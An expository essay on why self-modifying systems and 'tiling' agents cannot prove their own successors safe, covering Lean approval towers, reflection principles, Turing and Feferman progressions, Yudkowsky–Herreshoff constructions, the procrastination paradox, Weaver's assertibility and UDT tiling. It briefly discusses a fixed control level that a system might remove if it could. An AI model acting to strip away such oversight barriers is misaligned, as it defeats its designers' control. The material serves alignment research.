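Each entry on the approval list contains a Lean proof that its modification is conservative, so that fact can be used directly inside Lean. The list's soundness therefore has the form C → C, not □C → C, and involves no statement about what Lean can prove.

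A tower that learned from its own experience would need to receive new proofs while running. If it read them as text and checked them with a proof checker for Lean's logic, the checker's soundness would be a reflection principle for that logic, which Lean couldn't prove unless its logic were inconsistent. lean-emerald avoids this limit because its builder fixes the list of policies in advance.

### Policies with elementary soundness proofs

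Proving the disjoint-guard policy sound requires no facts about provability. If the current rule r returns a value v for a call, the guard of an accepted modification doesn't match that call, so the modified rule passes it on to r, which returns v as before. This argument works for every r and can be formalized in a theory much weaker than PA.

No computer can test a guard against infinitely many calls, so namin formalises the policy as `witnessPolicy`, which tests the guard on a finite list of sample calls. That test can't be sound by itself. If the only sample is (+ 1 2), the test passes a modification whose guard matches only (+ 5 5) and whose handler returns 0. Her soundness theorem, `disjoint_policy_sound`, must rely on a hypothesis about the calls outside the sample, though she doesn't state it in her description of lean-grey. Someone has to establish true disjointness separately for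 each modification.

A finite test would be enough if guards were restricted. Suppose a guard can test only what kind of thing the operator is, such as a number, a string or a primitive operation. Each level keeps a list of the kinds its rule may handle. Its policy accepts a modification only if the kinds in the guard aren't on the list yet, and the level then adds them. The policy accepts multn, so numbers go on the list. It then refuses addn, which would make numbers add instead. It also refuses badMod, because the standard rule handles primitive operations and they are on the list from the start. As long as the list is complete, a new guard can't match a call that already works, and a short induction shows that the list stays complete. T can prove this, provided that lean-grey's definition of soundness is relaxed to cover only rules with a complete list. Because the test is so simple,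 the policy also refuses some harmless changes, such as letting + join two strings.

A simple policy can be hard to verify. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a policy accepts only one modification, whose guard matches (+ n 0) only if n is a counterexample to the conjecture, and whose handler returns 0. A computer can easily run this guard, but the policy is sound if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

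| What the policy accepts | What its soundness amounts to | Can a consistent T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rejectAll) | No condition at all | Yes |
| Guards for unclaimed kinds of operator | A short induction | Yes |
| Only the Goldbach modification | Goldbach's conjecture | Unknown |
| Changes that T proves conservative | A reflection principle for T | No |
| Changes that a weaker theory S proves conservative | A reflection principle for S | For some S |

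PA proves uniform reflection for every theory that uses only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms. A program that reasons in PA can therefore verify a gate that accepts only proofs from such a set, but the gate would refuse changes whose safety takes other axioms to prove. Gödel's limit applies when the gate accepts proofs in a theory at least as strong as the one used to verify it.

### Letting a higher level vouch for a lower one

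If a level can't verify its own policy, perhaps the next level up can. namin writes that level N can verify modifications to level N−1 but not to itself, and compares this to iterated reflection in logic. To test the comparison, suppose each level n has a theory Tₙ, and its policy accepts proofs in Tₙ. T₀ is PA, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. Level n+1 can then prove level n's policy sound in one line, because one of the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ states this.

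No level can verify the whole tower in this way. Let T_ω be the theory that combines the axioms of all the levels. It can prove the policy of any given level sound. Suppose it could also prove, as a single sentence, that every level's policy is sound. Every proof in T_ω is finite, so it uses the axioms of only finitely many levels and is already a proof in some Tₙ. T_ω would therefore prove that its own proofs of conservativeness are reliable, and Con(T_ω) would follow as in the derivation for prove-T. Proving SafeEvolution for the whole tower requires adding reflection for T_ω itself, and the resulting theory doesn't belong to any level.

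Two consistent levels can't prove each other's consistency either. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T), where both theories meet Gödel's conditions. T then proves that if T were inconsistent, U would prove that T is inconsistent. Since U also proves Con(T), U would itself be inconsistent. But T proves that U is consistent, so T proves Con(T) and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

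A higher level also provides no independent check. Tₙ₊₁ includes all the axioms of Tₙ, so if PA proved that some dangerous change was conservative, every level would prove it too.

### Turing's progressions

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated what happens when one keeps strengthening a theory in this way. Gödel's theorem shows that a theory L is incomplete, but it also supplies a stronger theory L′. Repeating the step gives an infinite sequence of theories. A further theory combines everything in the sequence, and the process can start again from there.

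These stages are numbered by ordinals, which continue past the natural numbers with ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Each successor stage adds a consistency statement or reflection principle for the previous theory. A limit stage such as ω combines all the earlier theories. Turing asked whether every problem is solved at some stage, and warned in a footnote that the situation "is not quite so simple" as this sketch suggests.

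A theory needs a machine-readable list of axioms, so each stage needs a finite description, called an ordinal notation. In Stephen Kleene's system, suc(a) is the notation for the stage after a, and lim(e) is the notation for the limit of the stages that a program e lists. An ordinal such as ω has infinitely many notations, because infinitely many programs list 0, 1, 2 and so on. If e lists something else, lim(e) may not be a notation for an ordinal, even though it still describes a set of axioms.

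A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number x passes this mechanical test". Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence, there is a notation for ω+1 whose theory proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof, which works as follows for Goldbach's conjecture.

1. Write a program e that, given n, checks all even numbers from 4 up to n. If it finds no counterexample, it returns the standard notation for n. If it finds one, it returns suc(lim(e)). Programs can refer to their own code, so such an e exists.
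2. If the conjecture is true, e lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, so lim(e) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is one for ω+1.
3. If the conjecture is false, e returns suc(lim(e)) from some point on. The theory at lim(e) then includes the theory at suc(lim(e)), which has the consistency of the theory at lim(e) as an axiom. The theory at lim(e) therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
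4. PA can carry out step 3. It therefore proves that if the theory at lim(e) is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
5. The theory at suc(lim(e)) has this consistency as an axiom, so it proves the conjecture.

The resulting proof is no evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, because the choice of notation has already put the answer into the axioms. If the conjecture were false, the theory at suc(lim(e)) would be inconsistent and would still prove it. To trust the proof, one has to know that suc(lim(e)) is a notation for an ordinal, which is true exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

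The infinite sequence of consistency statements plays no role in this proof. According to the encyclopedia, an odd description of the starting theory can have the same effect. Let a sentence be an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is 0 = 1 and Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, this theory has exactly the axioms of PA, but its consistency statement implies the conjecture.

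This is a practical risk for a tower whose gate allows changes to its axioms. A proposer could submit the odd description, truthfully or not, as a description of PA, and ask the gate to add the consistency of the theory it describes. A gate that checked only the intended theory would treat this as routine and accept Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom without proof. The gate therefore has to check the description as well.

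### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing also hoped to reach Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that" followed by a condition that can be checked mechanically. The claim that a program halts on every input has this form. SafeEvolution also has this form for a tower with a finite description, because it requires that whenever a call returns a value under the old rule, some finite run under the new rule returns the same value.

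Local reflection isn't enough for this, however far one iterates it. By the encyclopedia's argument, it never proves more than the starting theory would with all true Π₁ sentences added as axioms. If the theory U at some stage stays within this bound, so does the next stage, which adds □S → S for each sentence S. When U proves S, □S → S already follows from S. When U doesn't prove S, "no number codes a proof of S in U" is a true Π₁ sentence, and □S → S follows from it. Some true Π₂ sentences lie beyond this bound.

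In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that uniform reflection reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. For each such sentence, some notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) gives a theory, starting from PA, that proves it. Pakhomov and colleagues give a new proof that shows where the information comes from:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct an ordering of numbers that a computer can calculate. The ordering has no infinite descending sequence if and only if φ is true, and a theory with the same arithmetical theorems as PA plus some reasoning about sets can prove this equivalence.
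2. Iterating uniform reflection along this ordering, with one extra step at the end, gives a theory that proves the principle of induction along the ordering. They prove this using Löb's theorem.
3. Induction along the ordering is strong enough to derive φ.

PA can verify that the ordering is linear. But induction along it is reliable only if it has no infinite descending sequence, which is the case exactly when φ is true. Feferman's own construction is much more intricate but, according to the encyclopedia, has the same circularity. Recognising a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

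Pakhomov and colleagues also determine how many steps are needed if one may use any computable ordering that PA can prove linear. An ordering of type ω+1 is always enough for true Π₂ and Π₃ sentences (a Π₃ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z"), while ω is too short for some true Π₂ sentences. So if SafeEvolution is true of a tower, some ordering of type ω+1 yields a proof of it, even if the tower uses prove-T with PA as T. But the theorem doesn't help the tower's builder, who couldn't pick the ordering without already knowing that SafeEvolution is true.

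Fixing a single path through Kleene's notations in advance would prevent anyone from choosing notations to suit a particular sentence. Feferman proved that along some of these paths, uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But no arithmetical formula defines such a path, so no computer could follow one. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that a broader class of definitions, which may begin with "there is a set of numbers such that", also fails to define one.

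A computer can follow the orderings that mathematicians find natural, such as the usual notations for sums and powers of ω. The number of steps along these orderings does reflect a theory's strength, and Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev used this to measure and compare theories. Beklemishev's hierarchy also separates reflection principles by the complexity of the sentences they cover. A tower built on natural notations would gain strength at each step without hidden axioms, but by Gödel's theorem no single computable sequence of this kind proves all true Π₁ sentences. Someone would still have to justify trusting the reflection principle at each step.

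### One step in climber

Amin's *climber* carries out one such step in Lean, where the part that changes is a theory. A proposer suggests a new axiom schema and a Lean proof that every instance is true, and Lean's kernel checks the proof before the schema enters the theory.

The starting theory, T₀, is a small propositional logic. Its formulas are built from atoms and ⊥ using the arrow → and a symbol prov, which turns any formula φ into a formula prov φ. The formula prov φ is intended to mean that T₀ derives φ. T₀ has two standard axiom schemas for the arrow. It also has the principle that anything follows from ⊥ and the rule that ψ follows from φ and φ → ψ.

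T₁ adds the reflection schema prov φ → φ. The certificate for this schema is a Lean theorem that everything T₀ derives is true. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives prov ⊥ → ⊥, which expresses Con(T₀), so T₁ derives Con(T₀). *climber* also has a proof that T₀ does not derive Con(T₀), and its documentation describes the two results together as crossing a "provably unreachable line".

This resembles Gödel's second theorem, but T₀ fails for a much simpler reason. The proof in *climber* assigns each formula one of three values: bottom, middle or top. An implication has the value top if the value of its left side is no higher than that of its right side; otherwise it has the value of its right side. ⊥ always has the value bottom, while atoms and formulas of the form prov φ can have any value. All axioms of T₀ have the value top under every assignment, and the rule of inference preserves this, so T₀ derives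 only formulas that always have the value top. But an assignment can give prov ⊥ the value top, and prov ⊥ → ⊥ then has the value bottom, so T₀ doesn't derive it.

Like any other atom, prov ⊥ can take any value in T₀, because T₀ has no rule that introduces prov, as the documentation acknowledges. T₀ doesn't derive prov ⊥ → ⊥ for the same reason it doesn't derive q → ⊥ when q stands for "it is raining". Gödel's argument needs a theory that can reproduce calculations about its own proofs, and T₀ has no numbers and no codes for proofs. It doesn't satisfy even the first derivability condition, since it derives p → p but not prov (p → p), which can have the value bottom.

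In fact, a theory in this language can vouch for itself. Change the meaning of prov φ in T₁ from "T₀ derives φ" to "T₁ derives φ". The schema prov φ → φ is then T₁'s reflection principle for itself, and everything T₁ derives is still true. The proof is an induction on the length of formulas:

1. Suppose T₁ derives ψ, and everything shorter that T₁ derives is true.
2. Wherever the derivation uses a formula prov χ that doesn't occur in ψ, replace it with ⊥. The line prov χ → χ then has the form ⊥ → χ, apart from replacements inside χ, and T₀ already derives every formula of this form.
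3. The remaining lines prov χ → χ concern formulas χ shorter than ψ. If T₁ derives χ, then χ is true by the supposition in step 1. If T₁ doesn't derive χ, then prov χ is false. The line is true in both cases.
4. So ψ follows from true axioms and is true.

T₁ would therefore correctly derive its own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the language is too weak to express the self-referential sentence that the theorem's proof requires.

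Another step in *climber* does increase what the theory can derive about ordinary formulas. Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true in classical logic, but T₀ doesn't derive it. If p has the value middle and q has the value bottom, then p → q is bottom, (p → q) → p is top, and the whole formula has the value middle. Once T₀ includes Peirce's law, it derives every classical tautology built from atoms, ⊥ and the arrow.

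A language model can also propose schemas to *climber*. According to the documentation, a typical run admits Peirce's law, double-negation elimination or a third classical principle, ((φ → ⊥) → φ) → φ. Over T₀, any one of these schemas is enough to derive the other two, so once a run has admitted one, the others are sound but add no theorems. The gate checks that a schema is true but not that it strengthens the theory, so a log with many admissions could come from a theory that gained no theorems after its first step.

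*climber*'s documentation describes a plan to extend the climb by giving each level its own prov symbol, which would take about 50 lines of code. Each new theory would again fail to derive its own consistency, but only because it has no rule for its newest symbol. For the limit in namin's open problem to apply, the theories would have to contain arithmetic and use it to define provability.

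## Agents that must approve their successors

In lean-grey, people write the policies and must vouch for them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that must do the vouching themselves. Such an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that doing so is good, and rewriting its own code counts as building a successor. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the same pattern repeats in each generation, like tiles on a floor.

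In a simplified form of their model, the agent reasons in a theory T that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem and also describes the agent's surroundings. The sentence good(b) means that action b either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing of importance. The agent takes b only if it has a proof of good(b) in T. Building a successor is good if every action the successor takes is good.

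### Judging an agent one cannot predict

A successor is worth building mainly when it can work out things that its parent can't, so the parent can't expect to know the successor's actions in advance and check them one by one. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. *Vingean reflection* uses this example to illustrate reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict. In the formal model, the parent may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements such as "every action it takes is good".

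Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this kind of reasoning a research programme in *Vingean Reflection*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) describes the aim as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists Vingean reflection with realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty as part of designing highly reliable agents. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they study agents that do because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

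### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent considers building a successor that reasons in the same theory T and follows the same rule. The parent would like to argue as follows.

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a T-proof of good(b).
2. So for every b, if the successor takes b, then □good(b).
3. For every b, if □good(b), then good(b).
4. So every action that the successor takes is good, and building the successor is good.

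T can prove lines 1 and 2 from the successor's source code. Line 3 is uniform reflection for the formula good. A consistent T can't prove it, for the same reason that T can't prove the policy prove-T sound. The argument is the same, except that badMod is replaced by an action that T can prove bad, such as destroying the only copy of a file that the goal requires. So the parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

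If the standard is lowered so that an action is acceptable when it is good or when T proves that it is acceptable, then T proves that every action is acceptable, including deleting the file. Under this definition, the parent seems to need only some proof, at some depth, that ends in a good action. But the definition also lets T prove "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable" for every action b, and by Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is acceptable.

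The missing proof about T is a separate problem from the unproved premises behind any proof about the physical world, such as the agent's prior, the probabilities from which it starts. Although a certificate for T would not help an agent with a false picture of its surroundings, the Löbian obstacle remains even if every premise about the world is correct and the parent and successor share all of them. Observations can correct a poor prior, but adding them to T as axioms produces a larger theory, which can't prove its own reflection principle either.

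### Successors with weaker theories

The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. In the sequence from the previous section, T₀ is PA and each Tₙ₊₁ adds uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because line 3 for T₄ follows from the axioms of T₅. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on. The agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve any successor by this method.

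Starting with a higher ordinal doesn't let the chain of successors continue forever. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but at most a million more generations can follow. The chain is finite from any starting ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the one before. In the hydra game, a hydra is a tree, and a player cuts off its heads one at a time. After each cut, the hydra may grow copies of part of what remains, with more copies as the game goes on. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for each fixed height of hydra, and it proves that it can do so for every height, but it doesn't prove the single statement about all heights. T₁ proves that statement with one use of reflection. So an agent that reasons in T₁ could rely on a program to halt when its halting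 depends on the player always winning, but its successor, which reasons in T₀, could not.

### Two ways to keep the same strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two constructions that let the line of agents continue without any theory falling below a fixed T.

The first uses an endless sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, .... Each contains T and has axioms stating that what the *next* theory proves is true. As stated, these theories are inconsistent. Raising every index by 1 turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, so U₀ could use its axioms about U₁ to prove that its own theorems are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition, so that the axioms of Uₙ state that *if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC*, then what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.

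If ZFC is consistent, Uₙ can confirm its own condition by a calculation on the number n, so it trusts Uₙ₊₁. It can't confirm the conditions for all n at once, because that would require proving Con(ZFC). This limit stops trust from transferring from U₁ back to U₀. Every agent in the sequence can therefore approve the next.

The drawback is that every agent believes ZFC to be inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every Uₙ refutes Con(ZFC)", and suppose that T proves X. Each Uₙ contains T, so it proves X too. If we assume Con(ZFC) within Uₙ, the condition in Uₙ is met, so whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. By X, Uₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. So every Uₙ refutes Con(ZFC). This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. The theories Uₙ are consistent, given suitable assumptions about T and ZFC, but they aren't sound.

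The second construction, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory, Tκ. The symbol κ stands for a natural number that the axioms leave unspecified. Besides the axioms of T, Tκ has one for each formula φ(κ):

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So if Tκ proves that it has a proof of φ(κ), it can conclude that φ(κ − 1) holds if κ > 0. Tκ is consistent if the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all of Tκ's axioms are true. If they are all true when κ is n, then φ(n) is true for every theorem φ(κ). This is exactly what is needed for the new axioms to be true when κ is n + 1. By induction, all of Tκ's axioms are true for any natural number κ.

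Now let safe(b, n) mean that action b leads to no failure within the next n steps, and let every agent take b only if Tκ proves safe(b, κ). Suppose that building a successor takes one harmless step. The parent can then argue in Tκ:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which anything could fail.
2. If κ > 0, the successor takes an action b only if Tκ proves safe(b, κ).
3. By the new axiom, safe(b, κ − 1) is true.
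4. One harmless step followed by κ − 1 steps without failure makes κ steps, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.

The parent approves a successor with the same theory and the same rule. Someone who trusts T can conclude that no failure ever happens, however long the line of agents, because the theorem is true for every value of κ. The parent can't draw that conclusion from its own theorem. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

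It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a statement about κ, and *Tiling Agents* says in its abstract that it only partly addresses the underlying puzzles. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a related scheme, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL and ran into difficulties that the theory had not led them to expect, according to MIRI's *New paper*.

### The procrastination paradox

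Avoiding failure is a convenient goal for agents that must approve their successors, because they can check it step by step. It is harder for them to handle a task that must be done *at some point*.

Suppose somebody has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. A new agent is in charge each day. It leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it at once. Let the agent on day n reason in the theory Uₙ from the first construction. It can argue:

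1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. In the second case, a later agent really will press it, because what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. Either way, someone will press the button after today.

So today's agent waits. Every later agent has the same proof and also waits, so nobody presses the button. Every agent follows its rule and every theory is consistent, but each theory proves a false sentence.

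This can't happen in a sound theory, where a proof that someone will press the button means that someone will. The argument also fails in Tκ, because line 2 needs κ to be greater than 0, so it gives an agent that uses Tκ no reason to wait. The paradox shows why consistency is too weak a standard for a theory that agents use to delegate. It also rules out a natural test for trusting a successor, which is whether each agent can prove that the next will do its job.

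### Choosing chocolate

A toy problem makes it easier to compare rules for accepting successors. In cousin_it's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

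A program that likes chocolate wins if it accepts no successors or only exact copies of itself, but either rule excludes nearly every harmless alternative. A less restrictive program accepts any successor that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is a winner. This program wins if PA is sound, but because of the Löbian obstacle, PA can't prove that the program wins, so the program rejects its own copy.

Limiting the length of proofs helps only for a while. Suppose a program accepts Y only if PA has a proof, at most 1,000 symbols long, that Y wins. There are finitely many such proofs, so a longer proof in PA can list them, repeat each one and conclude that every Y they cover wins. It follows that the program with the limit wins. Written out this way, the proof is vastly longer than 1,000 symbols, so the program can't use it to accept its own copy. A parent with a much higher limit could accept the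 program, but then the limits shrink from one generation to the next, as the theories did.

cousin_it first tries a conditional. X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts its own copy, since the sentence is then trivial. Unfortunately, X accepts everything else too. Call the sentence S. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y must be a winner, by the definition of winning. Because X accepts Y exactly when PA proves S, this observation has the form □S → S. PA can prove it, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, whatever Y is.

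The version that works counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. X again accepts its own copy. X can't lose in one step because it doesn't refuse chocolate. If PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose within two steps. Then its successors can't lose within two steps, so X can't lose within three, and so on for any number of steps.

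Counting steps blocks the use of Löb's theorem that made the simple conditional fail. If X accepts Y and X can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n steps. The two numbers would have to be equal for PA to derive a statement of the form □S → S.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes what the parent has to prove. A program is defined as good if it takes chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. This definition refers to itself only through what T proves, so it can be constructed using the diagonal lemma. Payor's program takes chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To accept its own copy, it needs a proof that whenever T proves a program good, T proves that program good, which is trivial.

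Payor thinks the older rule fails because it requires one proof of a fixed length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. The new rule requires only that a suitable proof exist each time a successor comes along. He credits the idea to a post from 13 years earlier and calls the solution brittle. For instance, his program refuses a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because T can't derive "T proves S" from "T proves that T proves S".

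Payor's program accepts only winners if T is sound, but consistency isn't enough. Let T be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This T proves that it proves everything, so it proves that any program that takes chocolate is good, even one that accepts all successors. Payor's program would accept such a program, which could then accept one that refuses chocolate. Payor's program can approve its own copy, but that approval is only as reliable as T, and the program has no proof that T is sound.

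### Assertible instead of true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, finds the same difficulty in simpler situations where no successor acts. Suppose a machine has permission to act once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory T, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine has now established □A but can't conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although the outcome is already established. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can't act.

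One could let □A count as permission whenever A does. This handles the case of the assistant, but not two other cases that Weaver gives. In one, the machine proves "A or □A", which should be enough, but it may be unable to prove A or □A alone. In the other, permission depends on the sentence "for every n, A(n)", and the machine has proved only that T proves each instance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could always infer "for every n, A(n)" from the statement that T proves each instance.

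Weaver proves that a consistent theory T of the relevant kind cannot always infer that a statement holds for every n, even after proving that T proves each instance. Let A(n) mean that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that it proves every instance of A(n), because if n isn't such a code, a calculation confirms it, and if n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, Con(T), which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

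Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. He adds an assertibility predicate to a theory of arithmetic, with axioms that distribute it over "and", "or" and "for every number". One may infer from S that S is assertible, but the axioms omit the reverse step, from "S is assertible" to S. They also omit "S or not S" when S mentions assertibility. The last axiom is that the theory's other axioms are assertible.

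The omitted step, from a sentence being assertible to its being true, would bring back the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the theory refutes L. With the omitted step, the theory could also prove that L is not assertible, because if L were assertible, it would be true and therefore not assertible. But "L is not assertible" is L itself, so the theory would contradict itself.

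The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, by going through a proof line by line, and that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the theory does not go on to prove that its theorems are true. Weaver then gives the machine a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This handles the assistant and both of the harder cases.

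The licensing rule replaces the inference missing from the theory, so the machine acts as if it had concluded that A is true, though it never does. Weaver proves from outside the theory that this is safe if the original arithmetic is sound, because the enlarged theory then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but its enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The designer who installs the rule therefore has to assume, without proof from the system itself, that the original theory is sound.

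Delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs, because the parent must approve every judgement its successor might make. Weaver's answer uses an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly 1 greater than the next. The parent acts only if it can prove that the goal is assertible to depth κ₁ (assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ₁ times). Its successor must prove that the goal is assertible to depth κ₂, which is stricter because a claim with fewer layers of assertibility is stronger. Trusting the successor's proof adds one layer, which brings the parent back to κ₁. No ordinary natural numbers fit the whole list, because they can't decrease forever. But every finite part of the list can be satisfied, so the theory is still consistent.

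Weaver describes his solution and the earlier ones as nonstandard and suspects that no ordinary solution exists. His rule also seems open to procrastination, because activating the next agent counts as an action and nothing in the permissions stops every agent from using its only action on that.

### Leaving one part fixed

Weaver also mentions a much simpler option, which is to let the second machine think but not act, or to restrict which parts of the source code the machine can rewrite. A reader of Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* similarly suggests that, for AI in general, it may be enough to fix a "meta level" in the learning algorithm and let everything below it become very capable. No part of the system then has to approve a new version of the fixed level, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise there. lean-emerald works this way, with a list of approved modifications that no program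 can extend.

Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, doubts that designers could be sure the fixed level would stay in control. If they don't know what algorithm a trained system has learned, they can't rule out parts of it that pursue self-improvement on their own. He also thinks it dangerous to rely on a barrier that the system would remove if it could, because the designers must then make sure it never can. The reader replied that good enough guarantees for the whole system would also limit its parts. That may be true, but it assumes designers already have such guarantees, which the fixed level was supposed to make easier to obtain. The fixed level works best when the possible changes are known in advance, as in lean-emerald.

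Demski has also lost interest in overcoming the Löbian obstacle. He thinks agents that maximise expected utility are more promising to study than agents that need a proof of safety for every action. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

### A tiling theorem without proofs of safety

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would prefer to rewrite itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

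The standard example involves Omega, a perfect predictor that flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that reasons only from the outcome it sees refuses to pay on heads, so before the flip it would prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

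UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT, chooses a complete plan, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Its theorem needs one assumption, fairness, which means that a plan's value depends only on outward behaviour. Every plan that includes rewriting has the same outward behaviour as some plan without it, so no rewriting plan can be strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every future action in advance never has to trust a later version of itself, and because no powerful agent could do so much calculation at once.

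UDT 1.0 chooses an action only for the observation at hand and must form expectations about its other choices, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and then has to press again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If the agent is 90% confident that its other press is red, the expected payoff is $4.50 for red and $1 for green, so it presses red. If it also had the option to press green and rewrite itself to press green the second time, it would strictly prefer that option, which is worth $10. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that the agent's separate choices are coordinated.

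In their first theorem for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues assume this outright and call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their later theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions, under which no action that rewrites a UDT 1.0 agent has a higher expected utility than the best action that doesn't. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proves this through a chain of comparisons, which starts by supposing that the agent could now rewrite its response to some other situation.

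1. By *fine-grained fairness*, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as only pretending to rewrite, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and a response in the other situation.
3. By *faith in joint argmax*, the agent does at least as well if it leaves the other response to a calculation of the best combination, without naming the response itself.
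4. By *action coordination*, that calculation picks the response that UDT 1.0 would choose in the other situation.
5. By *knowledge of the decision procedure*, the agent already expects to choose that response, so it can leave its code alone.

In the button example, step 4 fails. The best combination contains green, but the agent would choose red.

| Assumption | Could the agent check it? |
|---|---|
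| Each rewrite changes one response in another situation and causes no further rewrites | Yes, from a list of its possible actions and their effects. Most real changes to code would fail the check. |
| Fine-grained fairness | It can compare the two values under its own prior. Whether the world treats rewriting and pretending alike is a separate question. |
| Faith in joint argmax | It can do so if it is logically omniscient. Otherwise it must estimate the quality of a calculation it hasn't carried out. |
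| Action coordination | Only by working out the best combination, the kind of joint calculation that UDT 1.0 is meant to avoid. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | It can read its source code, but it needs other evidence that the hardware will run the code correctly. |
| Coherent prior | For a finite list of beliefs, yes. |
| Logical omniscience | No computer program satisfies it. |

No program can implement an omniscient agent, for a reason close to Rice's theorem. An omniscient agent would give probability 1 to every sentence that PA proves and probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. A program that calculated these probabilities would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. The agent in the theorem also has to treat its future choice as unknown while knowing how good that choice will be, which is odd for an omniscient agent.

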